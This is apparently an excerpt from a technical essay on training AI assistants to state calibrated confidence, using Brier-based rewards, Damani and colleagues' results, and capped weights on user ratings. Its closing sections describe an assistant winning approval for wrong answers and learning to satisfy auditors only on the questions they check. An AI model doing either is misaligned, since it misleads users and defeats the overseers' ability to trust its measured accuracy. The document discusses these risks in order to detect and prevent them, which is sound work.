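### Scoring a stated probability

An assistant can also say how sure it is, and training can score that figure. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. If s is the stated probability that the answer is right, and a is 1 if it turns out right and 0 if not, the score is

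(s − a)²

and lower is better.

Suppose an assistant says it is 90% sure that two drugs are safe together, but answers like this one are right only 60% of the time. It scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.33 (lower is better). If it had said 60%, the average would have been 0.24. Saying 30% would also have averaged 0.33, because the score penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence of the same size equally. If s is the stated confidence and p is the share of such answers that are right, the average is p(1 − p) + (s − p)², which is lowest when s equals p. Statisticians call a score "proper" if it has this property.

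The Brier score can't be the only reward. An assistant could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and saying that it is 0% sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding a point for being right:

reward = a − (s − a)²

An assistant that honestly states the probability p that its answer is right earns p² on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. Damani and colleagues prove that an assistant earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

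The logarithmic score is proper but doesn't work here. Its penalty is −log s for a right answer and −log(1 − s) for a wrong one, so it has no upper limit. If it replaced Brier's score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, and the assistant would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions with short accompanying texts. For some questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

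| Training reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance after ordinary training (0.50 on the scale used earlier for readers' judgements), but scored 0.69 after the new training. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before answering helped much less, reducing its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

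The model never gets a higher reward by declining to answer, because even a poor guess earns some reward if the model states its confidence honestly. The developer has to decide separately when an answer is good enough to show without a warning. Because this decision is separate, the product can require 95% confidence for drug interactions and much less for film trivia without retraining the model.

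Damani and colleagues describe a related method, tried by other researchers, in which the assistant's reward depends on how confident a listener thinks it is. This could suit a product that expresses doubt in words instead of percentages. They also cite *Honesty over Accuracy*, published later in 2025 by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, which is about training models to hesitate.

### Whether calibration carries over to credence tasks

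All these methods need some questions with known answers. Such answers are hardest to get for credence tasks, so a developer would like to teach calibration on questions whose answers are easy to get and have it carry over to credence tasks.

The results so far are only partly encouraging. On unfamiliar sets of questions, the new training produced less than half the calibration error of ordinary training, but the error was still 21 percentage points. A version trained on mathematics had an error of 10 points on mathematics and 25 elsewhere. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained on short texts also tended to assign probabilities that added up to more than 100% to contradictory answers. The unfamiliar questions all had short answers that a program or an answer key could mark, and none was about a lease.

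Some kinds of doubt probably carry over better than others. A model that has learned to lower its confidence when a paragraph is missing may also do so when a user doesn't say which country a lease is from. But if the tenancy law it was trained on is out of date, the question will seem complete, and the model may give 95% confidence to a rule that no longer exists. Long answers are also difficult because one percentage can't describe a page of legal advice in which nine statements are right and the tenth omits a deadline.

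I expect calibration to transfer only partly from trivia to law, but a team can measure it directly. If experts check 200 tax answers that the assistant called 90% certain and find 140 right, the true figure is about 70%, give or take 6 points. Until the next round of training, the product can treat "90%" on tax questions as 70% and add a warning. This requires a few hundred expert-checked answers in each subject, far fewer than training the assistant from scratch in that subject would require.

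The team should measure calibration after the last stage of training, because reinforcement learning can damage it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not after. A final round of training on user ratings could also damage calibration, since users tend to prefer a confident answer to one that accurately states 60% confidence.

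### Routing tasks and capping ratings

A training team can now give each kind of task its own signal.

| Kind of task | Main signal | Use of user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Search: shorten an email | Ratings, edits and written corrections | Full weight, if users rarely approve bad versions |
| Taste: a birthday poem | Ratings | Full weight |
| Experience: fix a dripping tap | Outcomes, and ratings given after them | Ignore early ratings of whether the advice works |
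| Credence, program can check: a long proof | The program's verdict | Clarity and tone only |
| Credence, experts agree: a tax question | Rubrics, audits and penalties for confident errors | A small, capped bonus |
| Credence, no answer yet: an untested clause | Calibration measured on similar settled questions | Clarity and tone only |
| Values: who was right in a quarrel | Narrow criteria, such as fairness to the absent person | None for the verdict |

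A request with several qualities, such as the script for the club's web form, needs several rows. In practice a model will sort the requests and will make mistakes, so when it is unsure, it should choose the row that relies less on ratings.

After the GPT-4o update, a cap on the weight of ratings hardly needs defending, but the team still has to choose its size. With the penalties of Kalai and colleagues, there is a simple way to do so. Suppose user approval can add at most B points to a confident answer and nothing to "I don't know". Answering then pays when

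p > t − B(1 − t)

With a target of 90% and a bonus of at most half a point, the real standard cannot fall below 85%. With a bonus of 5 points, it could fall to 40%. The team can decide how far to let the standard fall and calculate B from that. A cap stated only as a percentage of the total score doesn't guarantee a minimum standard, because its effect depends on how large the other scores are.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

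Suppose a new version of the assistant raises approval from 78% to 83%, while audited accuracy stays at 88%. Clearer writing might explain the increase. But if users still approve 82% of correct answers (r), a rise in their approval of wrong answers (w) from 50% to 90% would account for all of it.

To tell these cases apart, the team can repeat the earlier test of r and w on both versions. With 1,000 confident answers from each, this takes about 170 hours of expert time per version at ten minutes an answer. The test estimates accuracy to within about 2 points and w to within about 9, which is enough to detect a jump in w from 50% to 90%. Using the same questions for both versions makes the comparison more precise. The team should test each kind of task separately, because better emails could hide worse tax advice in a combined result.

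The questions used for monitoring must stay out of training. Once audits set the penalties, the assistant may learn to satisfy those auditors on the questions they check, and its score on those questions will rise whether or not it has improved elsewhere.

If w rises and accuracy doesn't, the team should go back to the previous version and lower B before training again. To find the cause, the team can start with the wrong answers that users rated highest, since further training on the same ratings would produce more of them.
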